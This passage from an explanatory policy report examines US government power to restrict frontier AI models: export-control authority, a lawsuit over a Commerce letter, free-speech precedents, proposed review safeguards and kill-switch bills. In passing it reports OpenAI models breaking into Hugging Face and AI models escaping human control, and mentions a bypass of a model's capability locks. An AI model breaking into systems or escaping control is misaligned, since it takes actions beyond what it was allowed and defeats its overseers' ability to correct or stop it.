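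A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would explicitly let Commerce control remote access to items under its export rules. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks this power now. A court might give little weight to a bill that hasn't passed, but its passage would remove much of the uncertainty. It would not resolve Rozenshtein's broader criticism, which Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises as enormous government power over advanced AI with no coherent legal standard for using it.

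### Challenging a decision in court

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the letter exceeded Commerce's powers and asked the court to cancel it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may not rule on whether the letter exceeded those powers, because there is no longer an order to cancel.

Future challengers will also struggle to contest the government's evidence, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the Administrative Procedure Act. People who think an agency has acted arbitrarily usually sue under that act, which requires agencies to explain their decisions and often to consult the public first. Without it, a challenger can still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution, but not simply that the evidence was weak.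 Anthropic's strongest complaint in June was about the evidence. It claimed that other public models could do everything the reported bypass revealed.

An informal request is even harder to challenge. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, there was no published order for a court to review. A company denied early access would first have to prove that officials, not OpenAI, had made the decision.

The First Amendment's protection of speech raises separate questions, and the closest precedents come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that this requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the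 ruling doesn't bind later courts.

An AI model differs from Bernstein's code in ways that could help either side. Bernstein wanted to publish his own ideas, whereas a model generates text that no person wrote, and a working exploit is closer to a tool than to an argument. But users also have an interest in receiving information, and most of what Fable 5 writes is ordinary explanation. Legion argues in its complaint that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. That protection comes from a different law than the one Commerce used, although Harvard Law Review finds similar free-speech values in an export-control exception for widely distributed software.

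A narrow lock would probably be easier to defend in court than a broad one. When the government restricts speech because of its content, courts usually ask whether it could have protected the public while restricting less. An order that blocked only working exploits would meet that test more easily than one that shut off a whole model. Better capability locks could therefore have legal as well as technical value.

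The greatest constitutional danger is that officials could use control over access to influence what a model tells people. The Center for American Progress fears that the administration could secretly demand changes to political content before allowing a model's release, and points to an earlier executive order against "woke AI". There is no public evidence that this has happened during a review, but the secrecy of the process would make it hard to discover.

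### Proposed safeguards

The people arguing about these decisions mostly agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic said so on the day it shut off its models, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a model if he disclosed the decision, courts could review it and Congress could overrule it. De Mooy also accepts early security review and offers the most detailed proposals for controlling it.

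She would set a maximum length for each review and let the model go ahead if time ran out. To keep it restricted, officials would have to name a legal power and explain why they were using it. This would prevent them from delaying a company indefinitely by doing nothing. There is some risk when a review runs late because the model is unusually hard to test, but officials should then have enough concerns to justify an order.

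Every review would end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would receive written reasons, with only genuinely secret details removed, and could appeal to another part of the government. In June, Anthropic had to infer the government's concern from conversations and from a report it believed had prompted the concern. With written reasons, it would have known what to fix, and a court would have had something to assess.

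The list of organisations with early access needs its own rules. De Mooy counted roughly 100 such organisations in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. A government could publish the criteria without naming every organisation, much as Anthropic later did for its own levels of access. The government could then reject a political party for not defending critical systems, and a rival party would know that the same rule applied to it.

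For public oversight, De Mooy wants the government to publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. It would also announce restrictions promptly and give its reasons. Officials who failed to report would have to notify Congress or an inspector general. Repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it, which is important because officials can easily ignore a reporting duty that carries no penalty.

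Courts and Congress may be too slow to correct a particular decision. If competitors catch up in about six months, a year-long lawsuit will end after the restricted capability is already widely available. An emergency hearing within days would help a company more, but the judge would need security clearance and independent technical advice. Time limits and written reasons are therefore more useful as everyday checks, while the prospect of a later judgment discourages the worst abuses.

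Some critics oppose giving the government an off switch at all. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act is a response to AI models that escape human control. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) cites the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that such a switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Nvidia has given a similar warning about kill switches in chips. The objection comes partly too late for models on a developer's servers, because the developer can already switch them off and the events of June showed that the government can make it do so.

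Another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for the most advanced systems, according to De Mooy. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to report serious incidents to congressional leaders. The Center for American Progress calls the Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act early attempts to address some of the issues.

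Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and have promised more oversight of AI companies. They will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. From January they can hold hearings and demand documents, so they may be able to get the August framework even if they can't pass a law. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Any bill that limits his power over access would therefore need his signature or many Republican votes.
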